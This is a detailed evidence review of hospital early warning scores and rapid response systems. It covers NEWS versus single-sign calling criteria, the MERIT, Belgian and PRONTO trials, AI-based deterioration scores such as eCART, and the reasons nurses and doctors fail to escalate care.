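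Hospitals disagree about this rule. The US Veterans Health Administration tells staff that a 3 in one sign should not by itself lead to any intervention or more frequent checks. At Tallaght University Hospital in Dublin, according to *Early warning scores and critical care transfer*, nurses call the emergency team for a single 3, as well as for a total of 7 or any concern about the patient. Depending on the hospital, the man breathing 38 times a minute could therefore get no extra attention, a ward doctor or the emergency team for the same score on the same chart.

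The evidence against calling the emergency team for every 3 is fairly good, but it doesn't count against calling the team for readings as extreme as those on the MERIT list. A patient scores 3 for fast breathing from 25 breaths a minute upwards, so most patients with that score are probably much nearer 25 than 38. The evidence therefore doesn't show that a patient breathing 38 times a minute is safe to leave to the ward.

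### The case for single signs

The main argument for calling criteria is that they are simple. A nurse who sees a systolic pressure of 85 knows immediately that she has to call. To use NEWS, she must finish all the readings, find the right band for each and add up the points. Holland and Kellett list the time this takes and the errors in calculation among the main drawbacks of NEWS. Software that adds the points removes most of the errors, but someone must enter the readings first.

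Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues make the strongest claim for single signs in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration outperforms* (2025). At their federal hospital in North Chicago, any one of 14 signs requires a call to intensive care, and an intensive care nurse and a junior doctor reach the patient within ten minutes. The researchers reviewed 182 calls and worked out what NEWS would have required. Only 10 of the patients (5.5%) would have scored 7 or more, and 158 (87%) would have scored 4 or less. Yet 58 of the 182 went to intensive care, including 46 from the low-scoring group.

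Those scores are not good evidence against NEWS, because Gazmuri and colleagues gave points only for the sign that had prompted the call, not for the patient's full set of readings. They gave that sign the maximum points, which they describe as a bias in favour of NEWS, but leaving out all the other signs is a much larger bias against it. Almost half of the signs that prompted calls had no equivalent in NEWS, and the second most common was "condition of concern". If a worried nurse had called about the woman with a score of 6 and given concern as the reason, this method would apparently have scored the woman 0. It also ignores the rule that staff using NEWS should call if they are concerned, whatever the total.

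The claim that the system prevented cardiac arrests is even weaker. The hospital had three arrests in 3,554 admissions, or 0.8 per thousand, compared with 1.4 to 11.8 per thousand at other veterans' hospitals. With only three arrests, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 2.5 per thousand. The study had no control group, and unlike other hospitals, this one has an intensive care team that has run the system for over 20 years. A fast response from people who welcome the calls may matter more than the form of the rule. The study does show that a low threshold doesn't have to waste the team's time, since two-thirds of the patients moved to a higher level of care. However, almost half of those moves were to the emergency department for assessment, mostly from the hospital's nursing home.

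### Using both

A hospital can combine the two designs. Queensland's public hospitals use a chart, the Queensland Adult Deterioration Detection System, on which nurses add up points as they would for NEWS. The chart also marks an emergency zone for extreme readings, and one reading in that zone requires an emergency call whatever the total. On a chart like this, the woman's small changes still add up to enough points for a review, and the man's breathing alone is enough to require an emergency call.

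This seems the most sensible design, provided that the limits for a single sign are extreme. The total detects most cases, and a few extreme limits cover patients for whom an hour's wait could be dangerous. Tallaght's rule also combines the two, but it sets the single-sign limit at 3 points, where the figures from the geriatric ward suggest that most of the extra calls would be false alarms. The large databases offer little guidance on exactly where to set the extreme limits, because so few patients have such readings.

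### Scores that a computer works out

Once hospitals keep their records on computers, a score no longer has to be simple enough for a nurse to add up. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues compared three commercial scores that they class as AI with three simple ones in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The comparison covered 362,926 stays at seven hospital sites in the Yale New Haven system between March 2019 and November 2023. In 16,693 of these stays (4.6%), the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care.

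The table gives results at a high threshold. For each score, the researchers chose the value whose specificity was closest to that of a NEWS of 7. Median warning is the median time from the first alert to the event, counting events with no alert as zero.

| Score | Type | Area under the curve | Stays with an alert | Deteriorating patients flagged | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
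| NEWS2 | Simple | 0.831 | 13.9% | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Simple | 0.829 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 8.0% | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | Simple | 0.757 | 16.7% | 64.9% | 5 hours |

eCART did best, and its advantage was clearest at a lower threshold, which the researchers matched to a NEWS of 5. There it flagged 13,989 of the deteriorating patients and NEWS flagged 14,055, almost the same number. But eCART produced alerts for 73,761 patients in all, and NEWS for 115,301. A hospital could have found nearly as many deteriorating patients while responding to 41,540 fewer.

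eCART's design also makes the choice between single signs and totals less important. It is a gradient-boosted model, which combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. In a points total, a fast pulse adds the same amount whatever the other signs are. A tree can give it more weight when blood pressure is low, or treat one extreme reading as enough on its own. eCART also uses trends and dozens of other inputs, including the highest breathing rate and lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours, so a patient whose pulse is always fast because of a long-standing heart condition is less likely to set off a false alarm.

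However, one AI score did worse than NEWS, which a nurse can work out by hand. This was the Epic Deterioration Index, which the researchers call the most widely available of these scores. Two earlier American studies had found the opposite, so Epic's ranking is less certain than eCART's. The researchers also have a conflict of interest, because their affiliations include AgileMD, the company behind eCART. Staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores during the study, which may have changed what they did, whereas the researchers worked out eCART and NEWS afterwards.

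These results are for algorithms from 2019 to 2023, and are a poor guide to what a model built today could do. Newer work has not settled the matter. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes the same model's development and a test on new patients, but the team overlaps with Edelson's and again includes AgileMD. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*, a recent comparison of simple scores with clinical judgement, ranked ViEWS first with an area under the curve of 0.875, followed by clinical judgement at 0.872. NEWS and NEWS2 were both significantly lower. The changes experts made in turning ViEWS into NEWS may have reduced its accuracy somewhat, at least for patients who have just arrived at hospital.

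Before the Yale results came out, Holland and Kellett thought that predicting death within 24 hours more accurately was unlikely to help patients. The results suggest that they were too pessimistic, since 41,540 fewer patients had alerts and staff could spend the time saved on other patients. But Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how often the alerts identified patients whose decline staff had not already noticed.

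## Do fixed triggers reduce deaths?

An alert can correctly predict a death without helping to prevent it. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a randomised trial that Bailey and colleagues published in 2013, from a study of 19,116 patients at one American hospital. A computer calculated an early warning score for patients on general wards, and its alerts were highly specific for death and moves to intensive care. The hospital sent the alerts to the nurse manager in real time for only some patients. Similar proportions of flagged patients in the two groups died or moved to intensive care.

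A hospital therefore can't tell from a score's accuracy whether using it will save lives. Researchers have compared hospitals and wards with and without a calling rule, and their results have depended heavily on how they made the comparison.

### MERIT

MERIT, the Australian trial that used the calling criteria set out earlier, is the largest randomised trial of such a rule. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (2005) reports that investigators randomly assigned 12 hospitals to set up a medical emergency team and 11 to carry on as before. They recorded events for two months, spent four months preparing staff in the first group, and then compared the groups over the teams' first six months of operation. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths, defined as deaths of patients without a do-not-resuscitate order.

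Staff at the hospitals with the new teams made far more emergency calls, 8.7 per 1,000 admissions compared with 3.1 at the control hospitals. But the rate of the combined outcome hardly differed, at 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.86 without. If the teams had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in 64% of such trials. Even if the gap was real, staff made about ten extra calls for each event they avoided.

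*Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009) later gave the figures for each hospital. The table shows their averages, counting every hospital equally, and these match the trial's published rates for the six months. The separate rates add up to more than the combined rate because a patient could have more than one kind of event.

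| Events per 1,000 admissions | Control hospitals, first two months | Control hospitals, six-month trial | Change | Team hospitals, first two months | Team hospitals, six-month trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined outcome | 7.08 | 5.86 | −17% | 6.58 | 5.31 | −19% |
| Cardiac arrests | 2.61 | 1.64 | −37% | 1.60 | 1.31 | −18% |
| Unplanned intensive care | 5.29 | 4.68 | −11% | 4.96 | 4.19 | −16% |
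| Unexpected deaths | 1.61 | 1.18 | −27% | 1.65 | 1.06 | −36% |

The combined rate fell by almost the same proportion in both groups. Cardiac arrests fell by 37% at the control hospitals, twice the fall at the hospitals with teams. Unexpected deaths fell somewhat more at the hospitals with teams, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Without the control hospitals, MERIT would have looked like a success, because serious events fell by 19% and unexpected deaths by 36% after the teams arrived.

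### Why MERIT may have missed a benefit

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Chen and colleagues put MERIT's power at 25% for a 30% reduction in the combined outcome, so the trial would probably have missed even a reduction that large. They estimate that it needed more than 100 hospitals. It had 23, which was too few because event rates varied so much between hospitals. In the first two months the rates ranged from 0.6 to 19.8 events per 1,000 admissions. By the end, the rate had fallen from 15.4 to 5.9 at one hospital with a team and risen from 1.6 to 4.7 at another with a team.

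It is unclear why the control hospitals improved, but their improvement made any benefit harder to see. The investigators did not publicise the trial there, and the hospitals had agreed to leave their cardiac arrest teams unchanged. Staff may have picked up the same ideas anyway, or the first two months may have been unusually bad.

Four months may also have been too short to change how staff worked, and six months too short to see the effect. Tobin and Santamaria (2012), in *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality*, linked teams to fewer deaths across Melbourne's hospitals after the teams had been in place for two years. They adjusted for patients' age, other illnesses and the calendar year, but the hospitals were not randomly assigned to have teams.

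The most important explanation is that staff often did not make the calls. Among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. If timely calls could prevent 30% of the events that MERIT counted, but staff made only 30% of those calls, events would fall by 9%. That is about the difference MERIT recorded, and it is far too small for a trial of 23 hospitals to confirm.

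A later analysis of the same data supports this explanation. Chen, Bellomo and Flabouris (2009), in *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, found that the more often staff called the team early, the fewer cardiac arrests there were. But the trial randomized which hospitals got a team, not how early their staff called. A ward where nurses call early may also take observations more carefully, or have doctors who come when asked, so its patients might do better even without a team. The researchers also did this analysis after they knew the main result was negative.

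The study with hospital-by-hospital figures, by Chen and colleagues, offers another reason for hope. Among hospitals with teams, those with the most events at the start improved the most. For every ten extra events per 1,000 admissions in the first two months, the later fall was larger by about six. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one. Chen and colleagues think this unlikely because the control hospitals showed a different pattern, rates at the hospitals with teams were closely correlated from one period to the next, and random assignment had left the two groups with similar starting rates. They also checked that the result did not depend on the two hospitals with the highest starting rates. However, the control hospitals showed the same pattern for cardiac arrests, and a conventional comparison of hospitals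 above and below the median found no significant benefit from teams in either group. Chen and colleagues call their results preliminary.

### Trials that introduced the system ward by ward

*The introduction of a rapid response system in acute hospitals* (Haegdorens, Van Bogaert and colleagues, 2018) reports a Belgian trial of NEWS itself, with 28 wards in seven hospitals in the final analysis. Nurses had four hours of training in vital signs, NEWS and a standard way of reporting a problem to a doctor, and the hospitals agreed on how doctors should respond. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward started without the new system and switched to it at a randomly chosen time.

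Unexpected deaths were about half as common with the new system, at 0.7 per 1,000 admissions compared with 1.5. But in a stepped-wedge trial, most of the time without the system comes early and most of the time with it comes late, so any general improvement in care looks like a benefit of the system. After Haegdorens and colleagues adjusted for time and for differences between wards, the odds of unexpected death were 18% lower with the system (odds ratio 0.82). The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.34 to 1.95, so the system might have prevented about two-thirds of unexpected deaths or nearly doubled them. The trial had little power because there were only about 75 such deaths among almost 70,000 admissions, fewer than the researchers had expected.

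In a trial by Jeddian and colleagues in a middle-income country, an apparent benefit also disappeared after adjustment. *Medical Emergency Systems/ Rapid Response Teams for adult in-hospital patients* (Allan, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of patients who received resuscitation fell from 4.86% to 3.61% after an outreach service began. The unadjusted odds ratio was 0.73, but after adjustment for time and for differences between wards it was 1.00, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.48.

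One randomised trial did find fewer deaths. *Introducing Critical Care Outreach* (Priestley, Watson and colleagues, 2004) describes a trial that introduced an outreach team to 16 wards of an 800-bed hospital in northern England, one after another. Among 2,903 patients, the odds ratio for death in hospital was 0.52 (confidence interval 0.32 to 0.85). But the team did much more than respond to triggers. It was nurse-led, had critical care experience, was available day and night, and spent much of its effort teaching, supporting and practically helping ward staff.

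The English trial by Priestley and colleagues probably overstates how much faster help reduces deaths, though some of the benefit may be real. Many people who die in hospital have illnesses nobody could have treated, so faster help could not plausibly halve the odds of death. In the Swiss study of complications after surgery, bringing hospitals up to average performance would have prevented about one death in seven. *Rapid response systems* (Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon, 2015), a review of 29 studies, rated the English trial at high risk of bias in how it assigned wards, how similar the groups were at the start and how complete its data were.

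### NEWS compared with other scores in England

When NEWS came out in 2012, English hospitals already used some kind of score or calling criteria, so researchers could compare NEWS only with those. *Type of Track and Trigger system and incidence of in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Hogan, Hutchings and colleagues, 2020) covers 106 hospitals with 13 million admissions between 2009 and 2015. In that period, 52 of the hospitals changed from another system to NEWS. Because they changed at different times, the researchers could partly separate the effect of NEWS from the general trend.

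After adjustment for patients' illnesses and the season, the rate of cardiac arrests on wards fell by 7.4% a year. The rate was a further 9.4% lower in hospitals using NEWS, and 9.8% lower in hospitals that recorded observations electronically than in those using paper. Neither NEWS nor electronic recording affected patients' survival.

Arrests could fall without visibly affecting total deaths because they were already rare. Wards had about 1.7 arrests per 1,000 admissions, so a 9.4% reduction is one fewer arrest in roughly 6,300 admissions. Even if each prevented arrest had saved a life, the change in total deaths would have been about a tenth of the study's margin of error. Another possible explanation is that NEWS prompted doctors to decide in advance not to attempt resuscitation. A patient with such a decision can die on the ward without anyone calling the arrest team, and the death is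 then not counted as an arrest. Hogan and colleagues cite research that found between a quarter and a third of visits by rapid response teams led to new limits on treatment. These decisions may spare dying patients a distressing and futile procedure, but they make the number of arrests a poor measure of lives saved.

### Reviews of the evidence

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments, assessed scores and response teams together in 2021. Its review, *Checklists and specialist teams to recognise and manage sick people in hospital*, covers 11 studies in 282 hospitals, including four randomised trials. The reviewers found low-certainty evidence from the trials that these systems may make little or no difference to deaths in hospital. Certainty was moderate for a combined outcome of arrests, deaths and unplanned intensive care, for which one trial gave an adjusted odds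 ratio of 0.98, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.16. That trial's size and outcome match MERIT's. An interval this narrow is hard to reconcile with MERIT's 25% power, so it's safer not to treat it as proof that the true effect is small.

In January 2026, Scott, Jackson and colleagues published *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, the first review devoted solely to whether NEWS improves patients' outcomes. They found 20 studies, and the 11 with usable figures on deaths gave a combined odds ratio of 0.79 (interval 0.66 to 0.94), or about 11 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. When they excluded results presented only in conference abstracts, the odds ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.78 to 1.07), so the benefit was no longer clear.

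The benefit also came entirely from uncontrolled before-and-after studies, which made up 17 of the 20. In these, researchers compare a hospital's deaths before and after it introduced the score. The Belgian trial and the two studies that compared separate groups of patients found no reduction in deaths. One of those two, the study of 106 English hospitals, compared NEWS with other scores, so it can't show whether having a score is better than having none. Its result still pulls the combined figure towards no effect. No study in the review reported harm to patients, which Scott and colleagues consider reassuring for hospitals that already use NEWS2.

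Studies of rapid response teams divide in the same way. Allan and colleagues found that 39 of 56 non-randomised studies reported a significant reduction in cardiac arrests, but none of the three randomised trials did. Maharaj and colleagues, who reviewed mostly before-and-after studies at single hospitals, calculated that the teams reduced adult deaths by 13% and cardiac arrests by 35%.

### Why before-and-after studies look better

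*A prospective before-and-after trial of a medical emergency team* (Bellomo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2003) reported one of the most striking successes, at the Melbourne hospital where staff dialled 7777 for the team. In four months before the team existed, 63 patients had a cardiac arrest and 302 died. In four months after it started, there were 22 arrests and 222 deaths, with about 21,000 admissions in each period.

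The "before" months were May to August, winter in Melbourne, and the "after" months were November to February, summer there. Bellomo and colleagues recognised the problem and checked the same summer months two years before the team started work, when there were 51 arrests and 275 deaths. Compared with that summer, the hospital had 53 fewer deaths rather than 80, so about a third of the apparent benefit disappears. The researchers point out that the seasonal difference was not statistically significant, and that new junior doctors had just started work during most of the "after" period, which should have made the team's results look worse. But Scott and colleagues found the same mismatch of seasons in many studies of NEWS and treated it as a serious source of bias.

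Comparing the same season in different years doesn't remove the general trend. If cardiac arrests in Melbourne had been falling as fast as they later did in England, they would have dropped by about 14% over two years without a team. Hospitals may also introduce a new system because they have had a bad year, and the next year is likely to be better whatever they do.

The hospital also changed more than its calling rule. For a year before the team started, doctors, nurses and other staff attended repeated talks and discussions, which may have taught them to treat patients sooner without calling anyone. Staff made only 99 calls to the team in the four months, and 24 of those patients died, leaving at most 75 survivors. Even if all of them would have died without the team, the calls could not account for all 80 deaths the hospital appeared to avoid. Bellomo and colleagues accept that the teaching,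 and a greater awareness of abnormal signs, may have improved care.

*Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* suggests that its Melbourne hospital did better than those in MERIT because staff called the team more often. It compares 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients with MERIT's 8.7, but the higher figure covers only patients who had major surgery, while MERIT's covers all admissions. Across the whole Melbourne hospital, the 99 calls come to 4.7 per 1,000 admissions, fewer than in MERIT. The number of calls therefore can't explain why the results differed, although the calls in Melbourne may have come earlier or for patients the team could help more.

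### The rule or the response?

These results could mean that fixed triggers do little for patients, because staff already notice most of those they can save. The results could also mean that triggers help only when someone makes the call and a capable person responds. Scott and colleagues favour the second explanation. They found that deaths fell more where hospitals introduced NEWS as part of a package, often with rules for calling a response team, than where hospitals introduced the score alone.

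That comparison is weak evidence, because Scott and colleagues decided on it after seeing the studies, and most of the studies were at risk of bias. The Belgian hospitals also introduced a package, with training and an agreed medical response, and their trial found no clear benefit. Supporters could also use the second explanation to excuse any trial that finds no effect, by saying that the response was poor. Researchers therefore need to measure the response rather than infer it from the result.

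The evidence is much clearer that a trigger achieves little when nothing else changes. Bailey's randomized trial found this. An American study of 85,322 patients, included in Scott and colleagues' review, tested an automatic alert to the patient's nurse at a NEWS of 7 or more. The combined rate of deaths and unplanned intensive care did not change significantly at either the university hospital or the community hospital. Results may differ when specialists elsewhere review a computer's alerts before contacting the ward, but that adds a new response as well as a new trigger.

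The most likely explanation is that a fixed trigger backed by a good response prevents some deaths, but too few for the existing trials to detect. MERIT's control hospitals had 1.18 unexpected deaths per 1,000 admissions. If a well-run system prevented a fifth of them, it would save one life in about 4,200 admissions. That difference is too small for any ward to notice, but it would amount to about 3,000 lives over the 13 million admissions in the English study. The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and the trials are compatible with a smaller benefit or none.

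Scott and colleagues doubt that anyone can now run a randomised trial of NEWS2 against no score, because so many hospitals already use it. Researchers could still randomly assign hospitals to different responses at the same threshold, such as calling a ward doctor or a critical care nurse at a score of 5. Such a trial would test the part of NEWS2 that rests on expert opinion without requiring any hospital to stop using the score.

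## Why do staff fail to call when the criteria are met?

In a missed escalation, a patient meets the criteria and staff either don't make the required call or make it late. MERIT may have failed to show a benefit largely because of such cases. Estimates of their frequency range from one in ten to more than nine in ten, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

### How often it happens

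Petersen, Rasmussen and Rydahl-Hansen (2017), in *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score*, report one of the worst figures. Staff at a Copenhagen hospital had followed every step of the escalation protocol in only 12 of 144 serious events (8%), such as cardiac arrests and unplanned moves to intensive care. One late set of observations was enough to fail this standard, and observations were late in 81% of the cases, so at most 19% could have passed however well staff handled the calls. Staff escalated appropriately for 60% of the patients who scored 3 or more, the point at which this hospital requires a call to a doctor, and for 41% of those who scored 6 or more.

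A sample of serious events also leaves out patients whose nurse called in time for the team to prevent an arrest. Studies that start with all patients avoid this problem. For *Factors affecting the clinical response to National Early Warning score triggers*, Kolic, McCartney and colleagues (2014) followed adults on an acute medical ward in London through their first 24 hours. According to the review *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019), staff in that study calculated NEWS wrongly for 18.9% of patients, and the response was inadequate in 25.9% of cases.

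The Australian trial *Prioritising Responses Of Nurses To deteriorating patient Observations (PRONTO)* (Bucknall, Considine and colleagues, 2022) found far more missed calls. Its audits covered the records of patients on 36 wards on randomly chosen days, whatever happened to them afterwards. In 2,680 audits the patient had met the criteria for a call, but the notes recorded a call in only 723 of them (27%). Only about 3% of all the patients audited died in hospital, so most missed calls are probably not followed by a death.

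MERIT's 30% is close to PRONTO's 27%. A later analysis of MERIT coincidentally found almost the same figure, 30.2%, for late calls. The table expresses all the main results as the share of cases in which something went wrong.

| Source | Cases counted | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and colleagues | 144 serious events | At least one step of the protocol missed or late | 92% |
| Bucknall and colleagues | 2,680 audits in which the patient met the criteria | No call in the notes | 73% |
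| MERIT | Patients who met the criteria before going to intensive care | No call in the notes | 70% |
| Nine studies reviewed by Difonzo | Patients with criteria in their notes | Call late or missing | 21–57% |
| Kolic's study, reported by Difonzo | Patients on an acute medical ward | Inadequate response | 26% |

In *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings*, Ede, Kent and colleagues (2024) cite a range of 10–50% for failure to escalate. Petersen and colleagues cite failure to escalate in 20–80% of serious events. Ranges like these combine different denominators, so their midpoints don't mean much.

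### Where the chain breaks

Many failures happen before anyone has a score to act on. In one study of five hospitals in Difonzo's review, only 17% of patients had complete records of their vital signs and reviews after major surgery. Staff leave out breathing rate most often. In most of the studies that measured this, they recorded it only 14–17% of the time. If a patient is breathing 26 times a minute and the nurse doesn't count the breaths, the NEWS2 total is 3 points too low.

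The 18 nurses in Petersen's focus groups considered late observations bad practice but said they were common on busy shifts. They looked after the sickest patients first, covered for one another, and accepted short staffing as part of the job. They also took extra observations when a patient's skin colour or breathing worried them, so the same nurse might observe one patient less often than the protocol required and another more often.

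Staff also sometimes fail to call because they miscalculate the score. In Kolic's study, these errors were more common at higher scores, where they are most likely to matter. In a simulation that Difonzo describes, only 11% of nurses trained to use MEWS, an older score, calculated it correctly.

A correct score doesn't help if nobody notices it. For *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, Ede, Jeffs and colleagues (2019) spent 55 hours observing 12 wards in one NHS trust. On one ward, a nurse did not know that her own patient had a high score. On another, the co-ordinator carried a folder listing every patient's score and what staff had done about it.

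Other nurses on those wards knew the patient's score but explained it away as "usual for the patient". They may well have been right, since someone with chronic lung disease can have abnormal readings even when well. O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues (2021) found in *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* that, for such patients, either the system produced constant calls or staff ignored it. Doctors can change the limits for one patient, but in the reviewed studies they seldom later checked whether the new limits were still right.

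A nurse may also call and get no useful answer. Observers in the NHS trust saw this happen at 23:00, when a patient's oxygen level had dropped. The nurse called a junior doctor, who said to call intensive care. Intensive care said to call the ear, nose and throat team, which didn't answer. Intensive care eventually came at the junior doctor's request, and the two specialist teams then disagreed about whether the patient needed a tracheostomy, a breathing tube through the neck. The nurse had followed the rule, but the hospital had not settled who was responsible for the patient. Similar problems arose for patients in beds outside their own specialty's ward, and one co-ordinator had to ring three teams to get a review.

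The last failure is not calling again after a first call. Staff in the NHS trust did not always do so when the readings stayed abnormal at the same level. A patient can get worse without the score changing, as in Petersen and colleagues' example of a breathing rate that rises from 25 to 44. In PRONTO, nurses repeated the measurements within 30 minutes of an abnormal reading in only about 5% of cases, so they often had little way of knowing whether the patient was improving.

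### Fear, rank and workload

O'Neill and colleagues reviewed 18 interview and observation studies from seven countries, with 599 participants, to find out why staff don't call. Fear came up in seven of the studies. Some nurses expected to be told off for wasting the emergency team's time, and others were afraid of looking stupid. Often they had learnt this from experience, because team members had asked them why they had called or had complained about being busy. An American nurse said that colleagues who "get attitude" from the team don't want to call again, so one unpleasant response can prevent later calls about other patients.

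Hierarchy came up in eight studies. Nurses can call the emergency team without going through the patient's own doctors, and some of those doctors took this as an insult. In the early days of one American team, doctors shouted at nurses for calling it. Healthcare assistants complained that they reported abnormal readings to a senior colleague who did nothing, and then got the blame when the patient collapsed. In Singapore, assistant nurses wanted a form to prove that they had told the registered nurse.

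Staff shortages also appeared in eight studies. The observers in the NHS trust heard about a Saturday when the only permanent nurse on duty on a ward was working with two agency nurses and a colleague from elsewhere in the trust, who did not know the door codes or where anything was. In Copenhagen, medical nurses thought too many patients had raised scores for them to realistically discuss each one with a doctor. The hospital's threshold of 3 was low, and staff there may have missed calls partly because the rule required too many.

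Both doubt and confidence can keep staff from calling. In three studies, nurses doubted their own judgement and wondered whether they were overreacting. In five, staff were so sure of their judgement that they did not call despite a high score. One British nurse admitted to a false sense of control, when an hour away from a patient was enough to miss a change.

Interviews can identify these reasons but not how common each one is, though the surveys in Difonzo's review give some idea. In one study, 51.8% of staff who had not called said they believed the situation was under control. In a Canadian survey, 15.4% of nurses mentioned fear of criticism, while 75.9% said they would alert the responsible doctor before the emergency team. Staff therefore probably miss more calls because they trust their own judgment or habitually go to the ward doctor first than because they are afraid, though they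 may be reluctant to admit fear in a survey.

Ten of the 18 studies interviewed only nurses, which may make missed escalation look like a nursing problem. In one hospital study that Difonzo cites, doctors called the team late for 29.2% of patients, and nurses called late for 17.6%.

An early warning score can also make calling easier. In nine of the studies, staff treated the score as permission to go over someone's head. The score helps a nurse who has to ring a doctor she has never met at night, because he has no other way to judge how good her assessment is. Acting on the score also protects her. An Irish participant said that anyone who ignores NEWS has no defence if something goes wrong, but "once you call you're protected".

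### When not calling is reasonable

Staff who want protection make calls that nobody thinks the patient needs. One nurse quoted in *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement* dreaded ringing doctors and would apologise, saying the chart required it. A doctor in the same study described such a call as "a box checking exercise". Another nurse followed the rule for a patient she considered stable, whose blood pressure was just inside the coloured band on the chart.

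In the 2024 study, a researcher shadowed staff in two NHS trusts for 105 hours and recorded 151 escalations. Ede and colleagues could classify 137 of these by purpose, and 49 (36%) only passed on information. Typically, a nurse reported a high score "just to let you know", without being very concerned about the patient or expecting a visit. In some cases staff knew the patient was dying, or someone had used the wrong oxygen scale. Ede and colleagues suggest that when staff don't escalate, they have sometimes filtered out a false alarm. That is plausible, but the researchers observed calls that staff made, so they can't say how often staff were right not to call.

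The Royal College of Physicians makes an exception for patients whose clinician has set a different threshold, and this can help distinguish a justified departure from neglect. If a doctor has examined a man with chronic lung disease and written down which readings are normal for him, a nurse who doesn't call about those readings is following a decision, but if she assumes they are normal because he had them yesterday, she is guessing, even if she turns out to be right. An outreach nurse similarly told the researcher that staff who decide not to escalate should document it.

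The PRONTO audits suggest that good judgement could explain only part of the gap. Bucknall and colleagues point out that nurses may have treated the problem themselves, and the notes recorded some action by a nurse in about 32% of the audits with a trigger. Even if all of those actions replaced calls, about four in ten audits would show neither a call nor an action by a nurse. The rate of calls also hardly depended on how ill the patient was. Staff called in 26% of audits that met the milder criteria, for a review by the ward's own doctors, and in 32% of those that met the criteria for the emergency team. If nurses were mainly screening out false alarms, the rate for the emergency team should be much higher. Some calls may have gone unrecorded, and some very ill patients may have had agreed limits on their treatment, but these seem unlikely to explain why two-thirds of the most serious triggers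 had no recorded call.

Patients whose calls came late also die more often. In one study in Difonzo's review, 61.8% of them died within 30 days, compared with 41.9% of patients whose calls were on time. In another, 15% of patients with late calls died in hospital, compared with 8% of the others. Delay probably causes some of these deaths, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. *A retrospective records review comparing the care of patients* (Ede, Pickworth and colleagues, 2025) found that, among patients who had scored 7 or more, care was better overall for the 50 who died than for the 340 who survived. Those who died were older and had more coexisting illnesses, so staff may have paid them more attention. Comparisons between such different groups can mislead, and a death is not evidence that someone failed to call.

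### The PRONTO trial

PRONTO tested whether persistent help from trained colleagues would get nurses to follow the rule. The four hospitals in Victoria already required staff to escalate in three tiers, from the ward's own doctors to the emergency team and the cardiac arrest team. Bucknall and colleagues randomly assigned 18 wards to facilitation and 18 to a control group. Nurse managers in both groups gave staff the national guideline and links to free training.

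For six months, each facilitation ward also had five hours a week from a hospital facilitator, a nurse with experience in education. Two of the ward's own nurses had a protected day every fortnight to help. They looked for barriers on that ward and responded with case presentations, posters, individual conversations and monthly audits that they discussed with staff. An outside expert supervised them. The main outcome was the percentage of audits with a trigger that also showed staff escalating as the hospital's policy required.

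| Wards | June 2016, before facilitation | December 2016 | June 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | 19% | 25% | 23% |
| Control | 28% | 31% | 35% |

The rise from 19% to 25% emphasised in the paper's abstract was statistically significant within the facilitation group (odds ratio 1.47, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.04). But the control wards improved too, so the fair test is to compare the two groups. The facilitation wards didn't clearly improve more. The ratio of the two groups' odds ratios was 1.24 in December (99% interval 0.69 to 2.30) and 0.92 the following June (0.51 to 1.65), by which time the control wards had gained slightly more. The last audit probably came about six months after the facilitators had finished.

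Those intervals are wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit. The researchers planned the trial assuming that staff already followed the policy half the time, but the true figure was about a quarter. Still, a ward that had received five hours of expert help a week was missing three-quarters of its required calls at the end of the six months.

Between the first audit and the last, the average stay on the facilitation wards fell by 2.2 days relative to the control wards, partly because stays on the control wards got longer. The change in deaths over the same period favoured the control group (adjusted ratio of odds ratios 1.89, interval 1.05 to 3.38). This result is not in the abstract, and it could easily be chance, since there were only 187 deaths across both groups and all three audits. It would be unwise to attribute either result to facilitation, because the number of calls hardly differed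 between the groups.

PRONTO worked only with nurses, which may be one reason it achieved so little. In the same audits, the notes recorded a review by the medical team within an hour of a trigger in only about 8% of cases. Reminding a nurse to call is unlikely to have a lasting effect if she has learnt that nobody comes quickly. Some hospitals improve over a longer period. In one that Difonzo describes, calls came late for 22% of patients five years after the emergency team started, compared with 40.3% in an earlier control group.

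### Electronic charts

Software prevents most arithmetic mistakes and can show a score to people away from the bedside, but someone still has to act on it. These advantages may partly explain why electronic recording was associated with fewer cardiac arrests in the study of 106 English hospitals.

A study by Tirkkonen and colleagues, which Difonzo summarises, compared ordinary wards with wards that had automated monitoring. Monitoring raised the share of patients with a recorded breathing rate from 17% to 75%. Yet staff failed to call for 81% of the monitored patients who met the criteria, compared with 53% of the others. Part of this difference may come from how missed calls are counted. A missed call is counted only if the chart shows that the patient met the criteria, so a ward that doesn't record breathing rates will have no counted failures to call about fast breathing. Even so, the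 81% rate means that better recording alone did not lead staff to call.

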